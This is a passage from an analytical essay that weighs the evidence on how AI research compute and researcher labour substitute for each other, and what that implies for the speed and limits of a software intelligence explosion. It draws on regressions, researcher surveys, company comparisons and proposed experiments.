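Davidson thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. He later leaned further towards values above −0.2, after the commenter pointed out that compute had grown much faster than labour without either becoming useless. He doesn't rule out a lower value.

He argues that within this range, ρ makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. That threshold seems too high. With equal shares and a thousand times the labour, the pace is 10 times today's if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times if it is 0. With 100,000 times the labour, it is 20 times or 316 times. These differences look small only in comparison with the much wider range of possible outcomes once labour has grown further.

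Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) describes a hypothetical company that replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, for 900 times the labour. Because researchers working in parallel duplicate some work, the paper treats 30 copies as only about 8, which leaves about 230 times the effective labour. Under the paper's assumptions that ρ is 0 and labour's elasticity is 0.5, research speeds up about 15-fold.

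With the same effective labour, the speed-up would be 7.5-fold if ρ were −0.2, 4.3-fold if it were −0.4, and 2-fold if it were −1. After considering several other methods, Forethought chose a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly to be conservative. The median is close to what the lower end of Davidson's range would give, even though the model has no ceiling.

The choice of ρ matters more for how far the process could go. Davidson tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that better software alone will achieve, within a year, what would otherwise take 100,000 times the training compute. With ρ at −0.2, equal shares, and effort that has to rise in proportion to efficiency, progress would be back at today's rate after a 32-fold improvement. A 100,000-fold improvement would require a ρ much closer to 0, or the effort needed for new discoveries to rise more slowly. Davidson thinks the returns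 to software research are better than this calculation assumes, but the low end of his estimate is consistent with progress hitting a limit early.

Cunningham and colleagues don't choose a value for ρ. They think it is unclear how people, AI systems and experimental compute combine, because little is known about the benefits of greater intelligence or how AI systems differ from human researchers. Their test of whether progress can sustain its own acceleration depends on the current elasticities, so they propose measuring these repeatedly as AI improves. An acceleration might be temporary if bottlenecks later weakened the feedback.

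A second measurement of labour's elasticity could be far more informative than the first. Suppose the elasticity starts at 0.5 and labour then increases tenfold with the same chips. The elasticity would be 0.09 if ρ were −1, 0.28 if it were −0.4, 0.39 if it were −0.2, and still 0.5 if it were 0. A company could distinguish some of these values of ρ even with rather poor data.

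## What do changes in prices and spending over time show about substitution?

A company's accounts for a single year are consistent with any value of σ. To estimate σ, we need to see how the company's use of compute and researchers changes when their relative price changes. The past decade should help, because compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers and AI companies now use far more of it.

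### Compute grew faster than labour

The commenter under Forethought's note who criticised Davidson's starting point also argued from history. AlexNet, the image-recognition system with which deep learning first clearly beat other methods, was 13 years old in 2025. The commenter estimated that over those years the compute available for AI experiments had varied by around eight orders of magnitude (a factor of 100 million) and labour by only three or four orders, yet companies still wanted more of both.

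Compute per unit of labour had therefore risen at least 10,000-fold. In the CES formula, the ratio of compute's elasticity to labour's is proportional to (K/L)^ρ. With ρ at −0.4, a 10,000-fold rise in K/L cuts that ratio by a factor of 40. If the two elasticities are equal now, labour's was only about 0.025 in 2012, and doubling the number of researchers then would have sped up progress by less than 2%. The commenter doubted that labour had mattered so little. With ρ at −0.1, labour's elasticity in 2012 would have been about 0.28, which is much more plausible.

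The commenter made a similar argument about more recent years. Three or four years earlier, companies had about a hundredth of the compute, and more labour would surely have helped them even then. When σ is below 1, the maximum pace of research rises in proportion to compute, so it should now be 100 times as high. Unlimited labour could therefore make research over 100 times as fast as it was then, so the limit set by compute is not tight.

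A defender of strong complementarity could argue that effective labour has kept up with compute because tools such as laptops have made researchers more productive. For labour to have kept up fully, these tools would have to have made each researcher at least 10,000 times as productive.

Davidson found the historical argument convincing against a formula that uses raw compute, but less so against one that uses near-frontier experiments. He guessed that the number of these experiments a company can run had stayed the same or fallen slightly, because training runs have grown along with companies' total compute. Labour had grown perhaps 100-fold in a decade, or tenfold after allowing for lower average quality and duplicated work. With ρ at −0.4, labour's elasticity would still be about 0.28 after a tenfold increase, so companies would have good reason to hire.

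### How spending responds to prices

Whitfill replied in the same thread that the commenter had left out prices. Compute had become cheaper by orders of magnitude relative to wages. Unless the two inputs are perfect complements, companies should respond by using more compute per researcher, so the growth in compute doesn't by itself show that the inputs are good substitutes. We need to know how much the ratio of inputs changes for a given change in the ratio of prices.

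A company that minimises its costs chooses its ratio of compute to labour, K/L, in proportion to (w/r)^σ, where w is the wage and r is the price of compute. Its spending on compute relative to labour, rK/(wL), is therefore proportional to (w/r)^(σ − 1). Suppose the company spends $100 million a year on each input, and the price of compute then falls to a tenth of its original level while wages and spending on labour stay the same.

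| σ | Compute per researcher | New spending on compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | $10 million |
| 0.7 | 5 times as much | $50 million |
| 1 | 10 times as much | $100 million |
| 2.58 | 380 times as much | $3.8 billion |

When compute gets cheaper, its share of research spending falls if compute and labour are complements and rises if they are substitutes. If the price of compute falls tenfold relative to wages, the ratio of compute spending to labour spending halves at an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.7 and rises 38-fold at σ = 2.58. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* applies the same reasoning to the whole economy, where cheaper AI will take a larger share of GDP if AI is a substitute for other goods.

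The commenter had made the same prediction. If compute and labour were complements, AI companies should have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as GPUs became cheaper, and the commenter thought this clearly had not happened.

But a rising share can have other causes. The weight on compute, α, might have increased because newer methods need more compute. If σ is exactly 1, a rise in α from 0.3 to 0.6 would multiply the ratio of compute spending to labour spending by 3.5, even if prices never changed.

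### Four companies over a decade

Whitfill and Wu applied the price test to OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using data from 2014 to 2024. Taking logarithms of the cost-minimising ratio gives a straight line with slope σ:

ln(K/L) = σ ln(α/(1 − α)) + σ ln(w/r)

They estimated the slope by regression, which finds the line that best fits the data. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year, although the years they list for each company add up to only 25. They gave each company its own intercept, so a company that always uses a lot of compute doesn't distort the slope.

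The staff numbers are estimates from the data provider PitchBook, which don't separate researchers from other employees. The wage data come from DeepMind's accounts for 2014–2023 and OpenAI's for 2016–2018, when OpenAI reported as a nonprofit. Job advertisements, salary websites and news reports fill the gaps. The price of compute is the rental rate, per unit of computation, for the GPUs each company probably used.

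Training compute comes from Epoch AI's database of notable models. Whitfill and Wu added up the compute for each company's models each year, and repeated the previous year's figure if the company released nothing major. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on OpenAI's reported spending in 2024.

The regression gives σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. When wages rose 10% relative to the price of compute, companies used about 28% more compute per employee. This implies compute and labor are strong substitutes.

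Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which progress depends on labour and near-frontier experiments. The number of these experiments is E = xK/T, where T is training compute and x is a constant that is larger if researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. If they can learn what they need at a thousandth of the frontier scale, x is 1,000. The estimating equation becomes

ln(K/L) = constant + σ ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) ln T

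This time the estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that labour and near-frontier experiments are perfect complements.

Whitfill and Wu also simulated random errors in each variable, scaled to how uncertain they were about the data. The standard errors rose to 0.66 and 0.42, but random errors of this size still don't easily explain the gap between the two estimates, which comes mainly from the choice of model.

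### One spending record, two interpretations

The two versions give different results because the price of compute fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Suppose that over some period compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, the largest training run grows 1,000-fold, and spending on research compute rises fivefold relative to spending on labour. An experiment that uses a fixed fraction of the largest run then costs 100 times as much relative to wages.

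The estimate of σ from the company's accounts depends on whether the input is compute or experiments. The company spent relatively more on the input in both cases, but compute became cheaper, which gives σ = 1.7, while experiments became more expensive, which gives σ = 0.65.

In *Estimating the Substitutability between Compute and Cognitive Labor in AI Research*, a forum post published two months before the paper, Whitfill and Wu said they would choose the near-frontier version if they had to. They reasoned that if the raw-compute version were correct, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't change the estimate of σ, but the estimate changed drastically. They concluded that compute could be a major bottleneck, though this didn't change their views by a huge amount. The paper doesn't choose between the two versions, but notes that the raw-compute version has relatively better data.

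### The same variable on both sides

The near-frontier estimate has a more serious problem than patchy data. Because Whitfill and Wu set K equal to T/3, the left side of the equation, ln(K/L), is really ln T − ln L − ln 3. Training compute therefore appears on both sides. If b and c are the coefficients that the regression estimates, the equation is

ln T − ln L − ln 3 = constant + b ln(w/r) + c ln T

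Moving the terms around gives

ln L = another constant − b ln(w/r) + (1 − c) ln T

Whitfill and Wu take b as their estimate of σ, but b now depends only on how staff numbers varied with prices for a given amount of training compute. An estimate of −0.10 means that a company had 0.10% more staff when wages were 1% higher relative to the price of compute. The regression contains no separate information about how much compute went to research. It explains 98% of the variation in the data, but partly because training compute is included in both the outcome and the explanatory variables.

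The assumption of a constant third also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, the input whose response to prices we want to measure. Suppose that in one year a company doubles its staff, its training compute grows fivefold, and the price of compute halves relative to wages. A near-frontier experiment then costs 2.5 times as much relative to wages. If the company runs as many of these experiments as before, σ is about 0.76. If it runs half as many, σ is about 1.5, and if it runs twice as many, σ is 0. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio of research to training compute has changed a lot.

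The ratio of experimental to training compute may well have changed. Davidson thought that OpenAI's largest training runs took much less than 10% of its compute in 2015 but no longer did by 2025, though he wasn't confident. A reader of his note replied that a company that spends $100 million on a model instead of $1 million could still spend another 50% on 500 experiments, each at 0.1% of the model's size. If final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, as Denain and Wu found, the ratio was about 9 rather than one-third. A constant ratio of 9 wouldn't affect either estimate, because the regressions depend on changes, but nobody has published the ratio for earlier years.

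The raw-compute estimate also assumes the constant third, but is less sensitive to that assumption. To lower σ from 2.58 to 1, the ratio of research to training compute would have to fall 38-fold for every tenfold rise in wages relative to the price of compute. A fall that large is possible if Davidson is right about 2015, but a modest drift in the ratio wouldn't overturn the result.

The shared variable also undermines the reason for preferring the near-frontier version. Training compute jumps when a company happens to release a large model, and each jump raises both sides of the equation. Adding training compute to the regression could therefore change the estimate of σ even if the raw-compute version were correct.

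### Trends and guesses

Whitfill and Wu repeated both regressions with different samples and methods. The table gives the estimates of σ, with standard errors in brackets.

| Data or method | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimates | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
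| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |
| Compute price adjusted | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

DeepMind has the best wage data, and its results are similar to the main results, so the main results probably aren't due to bad guesses about wages elsewhere. The estimate for 2020 onwards is more worrying because its standard error is too large to tell whether the inputs are substitutes or complements, and that period is the most like the present.

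Errors in wages and staff numbers affect σ only if they change over time. Suppose that in the data, wages rise tenfold relative to the price of compute and compute per employee rises 380-fold, which gives a σ of 2.58. Whitfill and Wu assume that salary is always 40% of total pay. If total pay doubled relative to salary, the true σ would be about 2. If researchers fell from all of the staff to half as the company hired salespeople, σ would be about 2.9.

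The compute figures are much too low in absolute terms. A commenter on the forum post calculated that the data implied about $30 million of research compute for OpenAI in 2023 and 2024, when the company had reportedly spent at least $1 billion in 2024 alone. If the data missed the same fraction of compute throughout, the error would affect only the intercept and leave σ unchanged. But an error this large makes it harder to trust that the missing fraction stayed the same for a decade.

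Companies' choices may also affect prices. If researchers become better at using compute, companies will give them more of it and pay them more, which will look like a response to wages in the regression. To address this, Whitfill and Wu used instrumental variables, keeping only the part of the change in relative prices that they could predict from local wages for skilled workers. This hardly changed the results. But local wages and compute per employee have both risen over time while compute has become cheaper, so the method doesn't separate a response to prices from other trends.

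The biggest weakness of the raw-compute estimate may be that it attributes the whole change in compute per researcher to prices, because the regression gives each company a constant intercept. Between 2014 and 2024, AI companies learned that larger models worked better, and investors gave them far more money. They would probably have used more compute per researcher even if the price of compute had never fallen.

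The commenter who found the ninefold gap between Anthropic's spending and its apparent elasticities also suspected that companies had changed too much since 2012 for constant intercepts. Whitfill agreed that bulk discounts and the costs of fast hiring might have changed over the period and biased the estimate of σ, and suggested adding past staff numbers to the regression. He also agreed that σ itself might change. If it started above 1 and later fell below 1, a software intelligence explosion could begin and then fizzle out.

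### Counting better algorithms

The last row of the table appears to come from another exchange in the comments. A reader pointed out that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments, so the effective price of compute has fallen even faster than rental prices. Whitfill and Wu agreed. Assuming that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, they re-estimated σ at 0.89, which is consistent with Cobb-Douglas and very different from 2.58. Their paper includes the same estimate as a check on how they calculate compute prices, but they describe the results as qualitatively similar.

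However, the correction seems to be incomplete. If A is algorithmic efficiency, the input is effective compute, A × K, and its price is r/A. The equation should be

ln(AK/L) = constant + σ ln(wA/r)

The equation in the comments includes A in the price but not in the quantity. This exaggerates the fall in price but not the response in quantity, which lowers the estimate of σ.

The mistake is easier to see by looking at spending. A company's compute bill is the same whether we count chips or effective compute. If that bill rose relative to wages while effective compute became cheaper, σ must be above 1. Faster algorithmic improvement brings the estimate closer to 1 but can't take it below 1.

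We can roughly estimate the fully corrected σ by assuming that steady trends account for both published estimates, 2.58 and 0.89. Compute per employee would then have grown about 4.1-fold a year, and wages relative to the price of compute about 1.7-fold. Adjusting both the quantity and the price of compute for efficiency raises these to 11.6-fold and 4.9-fold, which gives a σ of about 1.5.

The result depends on how fast algorithms improve. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) warns that a leading method for measuring that rate may be biased, because companies choose how much compute to use partly based on the quality of their algorithms, which the data don't fully record. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. These would put σ between about 1.9 and 1.3, if the regression's other assumptions held.

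The exchange also changed the conditions for a software intelligence explosion. In the paper's model, better algorithms increase AI labour but not research compute. But if doubling efficiency doubles both the AI labour and the experiments a company can run, it doubles research effort whatever σ is. Explosive growth then requires only that φ + λ exceed 1, even if the inputs are complements. If efficiency improves more slowly for experiments than for AI labour, the slower improvement in experiments limits progress when σ is below 1.

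None of this helps if only near-frontier experiments count, because the frontier training run becomes more efficient too. A company might avoid this problem if it stopped making its models more capable for a while. It could then train models of the same ability with less and less compute, and run more experiments relative to the size of those models.

### Evidence from published research

In an earlier study, *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) estimated σ from research results rather than from companies' responses to prices. They collected data on 151 deep-learning models for image classification or object detection published between 2012 and 2021. For each model, they compared the compute used and the research team's ability with the improvement over earlier methods.

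To measure ability, they trained a neural network on 49,251 machine-learning papers. The network compressed information about each paper's authors into a single number, then used that number to predict the paper's citations and the standing of its journal or conference. They took this number as the team's human capital, or quality-adjusted labour.

With both tasks combined, 1% more compute was associated with about 0.15–0.18% faster progress, and 1% more human capital with about 0.28–0.30%. A company that minimised its costs would therefore spend a little over a third of its budget on compute. That share ranged from 29% to 44% across all the main estimates.

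Besiroglu and colleagues then tested whether the benefit of one input depended on how much of the other a team had. Their estimates of σ clustered tightly around 1 and were slightly above 1 for the tasks with the most data.

The study compares papers published at around the same time, so it is less likely to confuse substitution with a trend towards more compute. It also doesn't assume that anyone minimised costs. But it measures the compute used for each published model, rather than for all the experiments behind it. It also counts any gain in accuracy as progress, even one that came simply from training a larger model, so a σ near 1 for this kind of progress may not apply to the search for more efficient algorithms.

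The formula used in the test is also an approximation that works best when σ is close to 1. The test provides some support for Cobb-Douglas over the range of teams in the data, but little evidence about a company with a thousand times as much labour per chip.

The implied compute share is well below the shares in most versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts. If σ were 1 and the weights were constant, the share wouldn't change as compute became cheaper. Either the leading companies' research depends more on compute than computer vision did, or σ is above 1, or the two kinds of estimate measure different things.

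### After 2024

Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, list no newer estimate of σ in their September 2026 review. They call the 2025 findings inconclusive because the data are poor and it is unclear whether the need for experimental compute increases with training compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published a month later, still cites the 2025 study on this point. Its own model assumes a σ below 1, but that σ measures substitution between research tasks rather than between labour and compute.

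Recent growth rates don't settle whether σ is above or below 1. Leading companies' staff has grown two- to threefold a year, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If wages rose 40% a year relative to the price of compute and staff doubled each year, compute per employee rose 65% a year and σ is about 1.5. If staff tripled instead, compute per employee rose only 10% a year and σ is about 0.3.

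The rise in chip rental prices in 2026 may be a better test because it went against the long-run trend. If compute and labour are complements, compute should take up a larger share of the research budget when it becomes more expensive.

Anthropic's compute spending, excluding compute used to serve customers, grew about fivefold in a year, while its personnel costs grew about 3.5-fold. We would expect this pattern if compute and labor were complements, but the compute figure is for the first half of 2026 and the personnel figure is for the third quarter. Older contracts may also have protected Anthropic from the rise in compute prices, and its compute spending was already growing quickly before that rise.

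## What do researchers' estimates, comparisons between companies and experiments add?

Anthropic's accounts can't show how much faster its research would go with twice the chips and the same staff, but we could study this in ways that don't depend on prices. We could ask its researchers, who may have some idea because they see every day what slows their work. We could also compare companies with very different amounts of compute, or give some teams more of one input and see what happens.

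### Five interviews

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers described a scenario, also used in Forethought's model of a software intelligence explosion, in which each employee is replaced by 30 AI copies that think 30 times as fast, giving 900 times the labour. In this scenario, compute for experiments and training keeps growing at its recent rate, and the copies run on additional chips.

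Each researcher picked a large project from their past and estimated how long it would have taken in this scenario. They then estimated how quickly leading companies would make progress that normally takes several years or decades. The table converts their answers into speed-ups.

| Researcher | Own project | Three to five years of progress | Ten years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 to 3 |
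| 2 | 2 to 10 | 3.3 | No estimate |
| 3 | 8 to 11, perhaps far more | No estimate | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 | 5 to 10 |

Most of the five named the time that experiments take to run as the main constraint. The question largely determined this answer, so it doesn't strongly support a compute bottleneck. Once a company has 900 times the labour, something else is almost bound to hold it back. Someone who thought that one more colleague would be very useful today could still have given this answer.

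One researcher said that compute already limited experiments because a backlog of them was waiting to run, but teams with fixed compute budgets would probably have a backlog anyway. Running time also isn't quite the same as compute, because when each experiment depends on the results of the last, more chips shorten the series only if they make each experiment run faster.

The speed-ups are more useful than the named constraint because they concern a far larger increase in labour than any company has paid for. Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), which accompanies the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, puts the typical estimate at about a fivefold speed-up. That implies a ρ of about −0.34 and a ceiling of about 8 times the present pace, if compute and labour have equal elasticities today and 900 times the labour is equivalent to only 230 times as much after allowing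 for duplicated work, as in Forethought's model.

However, Kokotajlo and Lifland double the answer. The interviewers asked about AI progress as a whole, and roughly half of that comes from larger training runs, which the copies don't speed up. To make all progress five times as fast, software would have to improve about ten times as fast. That implies a ρ of about −0.11 and a ceiling of around 400. The correction is reasonable, and it raises the ceiling implied by five people's guesses about fiftyfold.

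The guesses don't fit together very well. The interviewers asked how much it would help to eliminate bugs, design experiments better, run them at smaller scales and allocate people and chips better. The third researcher's answers multiply to at least 400, but the same person expected overall progress to be only 20 times as fast. Some of these gains may overlap, and most of the answers covered only the experimental part of a project. Still, the researchers seem to have guessed each number separately. The fourth researcher expected the speed-up to shrink over a longer period, while the first and fifth expected it to grow.

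Researchers' comments on particular kinds of work may be more reliable. They said that coding time usually limits small experiments, so faster coding would allow many more of them. Large experiments lose less time to bugs, because teams have usually fixed most bugs at a smaller scale. One researcher thought that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, was limited more by talent than by compute. If they are right, a company doesn't have a single elasticity of labour. Extra staff would add a lot to some projects and very little to others, and a company-wide wage bill doesn't show the difference.

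The interviewers found all five people through their own professional contacts. Forethought thinks the interviewees' views best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress over the next decade.

### What better researchers would add

Davidson's sixfold figure for a company of the best researchers, compared with one of median researchers, comes from Kokotajlo and Lifland. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they asked eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind for their estimates. The median was 6.25, higher than the 4 they had expected.

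But a real company already employs some of its best people, so Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that half of the improvement remains to be gained from today's mix of staff. On a logarithmic scale, half of a 6.25-fold improvement is its square root, or 2.5-fold.

This weakens Forethought's use of the survey against low values of ρ. The survey's 6.25 is above the ceiling of 5.7 for a ρ of −0.4, but its baseline isn't today's company. The comparable figure is 2.5, well below the ceiling. An effect of that size would still be large, since by the formula a company would need about 11 times as much labour of the present quality to achieve it.

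The respondents attributed a factor of 3.25 to better choice of experiments alone. This kind of skill is the most likely to make up for a shortage of chips, because a company that runs fewer useless experiments can learn more from the same compute. Salaries don't measure this effect, because they reflect the value of one outstanding person, and the respondents were estimating what would happen if everyone were outstanding.

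We can't calculate labour's elasticity from the survey, though, because it doesn't measure how much more labour an excellent researcher supplies than a median one. If the elasticity were 0.5 and constant, each of the best researchers would have to supply as much labour as 39 median researchers to make the company 6.25 times as fast.

### Ten times the compute

Other researchers have guessed how useful more compute would be. In 2024 a member of Google's Gemini team said the programme might be about five times faster with ten times the compute. Since 10 to the power of 0.7 is about 5, this implies an elasticity of 0.7.

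Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes the remark in support of its claim that computing power limits AI companies and researchers don't. The number is less extreme than that. If doubling both inputs doubles the pace, an elasticity of 0.7 for compute leaves 0.3 for labour, so doubling the staff alone would speed the programme up by about 23%. (With ρ at −0.4, the same remark implies an elasticity of 0.79 today, which would fall as compute grew.)

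The researcher made this remark more than two years ago, as a rough guess. It also concerned the whole Gemini programme. With ten times the compute, Google could train much larger models even if nobody found a better algorithm, so 0.7 probably overstates the effect of compute on research alone.

Kokotajlo and Lifland later got much lower answers from two informal polls, one on Twitter and one among AI safety researchers on Slack. They suspected that both groups needed less compute than researchers at leading companies, so they added their own guess for those companies.

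| Who made the guess | Compute | Pace of research | Implied elasticity of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini researcher, 2024 | 10 times | 5 times | 0.70 |
| 185 people on Twitter | 10 times | 1.2 to 2 times | 0.08 to 0.30 |
| Six AI safety researchers | 10 times | 1.18 times | 0.07 |
| The same six | One tenth | 0.6 times | 0.22 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, for leading companies | One tenth | 0.4 times | 0.40 |

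The commenter's guess that doubling Anthropic's GPUs would multiply its output by 1.18 is also near the lower end, at 0.24. More recent surveys are less comparable. The 2026 surveys that Cunningham and colleagues list are about how much AI tools increase people's productivity, which tells us little about what more chips would do.

The six safety researchers thought that losing nine-tenths of their compute would hurt much more than having ten times as much would help. Together, the two answers are enough to work out both unknowns in the CES formula, whereas a company's accounts for a single year are not. If returns to scale are constant, compute's elasticity is 0.12 and ρ is about −0.58. With these values, unlimited labour would make their research about 38 times as fast. These estimates deserve little weight because they come from only six people, whose answers to the second question ranged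 from 0.2 to 1, but asking frontier researchers the same two questions would take little effort.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also use the answers about compute to estimate the value of faster labour. If everyone at a company suddenly worked 30 times as fast, each person would have a thirtieth of the compute per hour of their own working time. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this would cut progress per working hour to 22% of its usual rate. Thirty times 22% is about 7, so the company would progress about seven times as fast. The calculation doesn't apply to a company with 30 times as many people, because they may duplicate one another's work or spend time reviewing one another's code.

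### What the question leaves out

These numbers vary partly because people are answering different questions. Some researchers may be thinking of their own project and others of the whole company. In an interview published by AIhub, for example, researchers who had surveyed academics about compute said that those with little of it had already chosen subjects that don't need much. Such an academic might honestly say that ten times the compute would hardly help, because they never started the projects that needed it.

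The same problem arises inside a company. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that if a company's most valuable team had all of the company's compute instead of a fifth, it would work only about 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle while the team wrote code. That implies an elasticity of 0.25 for the team. The elasticity for the whole company could be higher, since other teams would have experiments ready to run.

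The time a company has to adjust also matters. If it received ten times the chips tomorrow, its researchers would have few experiments ready for them. After a year, they would have written new software and planned larger experiments, and might have dropped methods chosen mainly to save compute. A long-run elasticity should therefore be higher than a short-run one, but few of these questions specified a time period.

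Respondents may also make different assumptions about what stays fixed. If compute grows tenfold, a respondent might assume that the company will hire more staff to use it, or that its competitors will also get more chips. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute of eight AI forecasting experts and ten people with strong forecasting records. One question was how likely AI progress was to become more than three times as fast after AI matched top human researchers. Such forecasts are useful for planning, but a respondent who expects a large speed-up may be counting on more investment and chips as well as more labour.

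### Companies with a tenth of the compute

Comparisons between companies depend less on imagination than researchers' estimates do. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If smaller companies could make up for such a gap with good researchers, that would be evidence that labour can replace compute.

If the elasticities are 0.6 for compute and 0.4 for labour, and σ is 1, the formula implies that a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute would need 32 times their labour to keep up. If the elasticities are equal and ρ is −0.4, no amount of labour would be enough. A single company that matched the leaders on a tenth of their research compute, without outside help, would therefore be strong evidence against the pessimists' formula.

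Such companies seem to exist. Epoch notes that Chinese developers haven't fallen far behind the frontier, and that the best openly available models trail the best closed ones by a roughly constant lag. But a constant lag doesn't prove much by itself, because it could persist even if compute were the only thing that mattered. If every company's compute grows 3.3-fold a year, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute will always have what the leader had a little under two years earlier.

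After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several other companies released their own within months, sometimes using several times less training compute. This much shorter lag needs another explanation, since something evidently made up for part of the difference in compute.

The most likely explanation is that companies copy each other. Once one company has shown that a method works, others no longer have to spend compute finding out which of many ideas is worth pursuing. Epoch gives an example from biology, where a small academic team came close to reproducing Google DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 within seven months. The team knew the outline of AlphaFold 2's design but not the details.

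A follower can also train its model on a leader's outputs, which the industry loosely calls distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its model Claude. Epoch thinks distillation might cut the compute needed several-fold, though it calls the evidence patchy. A company that does this benefits from the leader's compute, so its own spending understates how much compute its model required.

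Copying doesn't seem to replace research altogether, since MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. Leading companies can also copy what their smaller rivals publish. Epoch concludes that smaller companies probably can't fully make up for a tenfold gap, and that compute is the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier.

DeepSeek is the best-known example of a company achieving strong results with relatively little compute. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) compares its V3 model with Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. The final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours for V3 and 30.8 million, on more powerful chips, for Llama. But an efficient final run is a result of good research, and doesn't show how much compute that research needed. DeepSeek could have used many times as much compute on the experiments that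 made V3 efficient. To learn about substitution between researchers and compute, we would have to compare the two companies' research staff and experimental compute.

Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after Epoch adjusts for the cost of living. This fits the view that a researcher with fewer chips adds less. If labour could easily replace compute, we might instead expect a company short of chips to compete especially hard for researchers. If DeepSeek had a tenth as many chips per researcher and pay followed marginal products, half the pay would imply an elasticity of about 0.3 for compute. But I would not treat the pay gap as a measurement of anything, because DeepSeek hires in a different labour market and the American companies earn far more from their research.

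Talent also makes the comparison harder. Epoch points out that OpenAI and Google, which both have a great deal of compute, developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. But both can also afford to hire the best researchers, so we can't tell from this record whether compute or talent contributed more.

### Changing the inputs on purpose

Ho and Whitfill proposed in 2025 assigning compute budgets to researchers at random and measuring how much each researcher achieves. The researchers with more compute would then be no more talented, on average, than the others, so a company could separate the effect of compute from that of talent. The experiment would measure compute's elasticity directly, with labour fixed. Cost shares give only the ratio between the elasticities of compute and labour, and they depend on the company having chosen its inputs well.

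To estimate σ, the company would also have to vary labour. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and compute. The changes need to be large. Suppose equally well-resourced teams often differ by a factor of 1.6 in what they achieve because of luck and skill, and that both inputs have an elasticity of 0.5. To tell a ρ of −0.4 from a ρ of 0 by doubling some teams' labour, the company would need about 6,800 teams in each group. If it gave them ten times the labour, it would need about 60 in each group.

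No company could easily find ten times the staff for 60 teams, and Cunningham and colleagues accept that the experiment would be expensive. They suggest using AI labour instead, because a company can give one team ten times as many AI agents as another and remove them a month later. The result would show how well current AI labour replaces experimental compute. The result for people might be very different, particularly if the agents write good code but choose poor experiments. The company would also have to count the chips used to run agents separately from those used for experiments, because otherwise the teams with more labour would also have more compute.

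Even a well-run trial would measure what helps a team, which may differ from what helps the company. A team with extra chips might make a discovery that another team was about to make anyway, or one that every other team can use.

The cheapest of their proposals is the survey that asks managers about the effect of doubling researchers, compute or both. The answers about doubling only one input could distinguish a company where researchers and compute are perfect complements from one where more of either helps by itself, even if both companies pay the same salaries and buy the same chips. The answer about doubling both would show whether progress grows in proportion to the inputs, which cost shares can't show.

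In September 2026 all three proposals were still on Cunningham and colleagues' list of data they would like AI companies to provide.

Ho and Whitfill also wanted experiments to test whether algorithms that work in small training runs work in large ones. The results would help settle whether only near-frontier experiments count, which can't be determined from salaries or compute spending. Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ depends almost entirely on the answer.

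Josephson and his colleagues at the University of Chicago had already tried something similar on a small budget. They tested several well-known improvements on a language model with 165 million parameters, about a ninth the size of the full GPT-2. Three of them together cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 3.5. Another, which saves memory in large models, gave no benefit in training at this size. From the published literature, they judged that the field's largest advances, worth 10 to 50 times the compute, had shown their full value only at large scale. They estimated that such advances account for perhaps 99% of all the gains so far.

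If that pattern holds, a company with plenty of labour and a fixed stock of chips might find many small improvements but miss the big ones. However, nearly all of the 99% comes from a single invention, the transformer, and designs derived from it. The team also ran its own tests at only one scale, so its claims about large models depend on other people's results.

Davidson has argued that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, since algorithms have kept improving even though the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than before. Josephson thinks this overlooks how large a "small" experiment at a leading company has become. It may use hundreds of the best chips, far more compute than most outsiders have, and he suspects this is enough to identify promising methods without constant runs at full scale. His reply supports the view that compute-rich companies have an advantage,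 but he also concedes much of Davidson's point. A direct test would have to try the same methods on models ranging from small to the largest, and Ho and Whitfill note that very few organisations have enough compute to do that.

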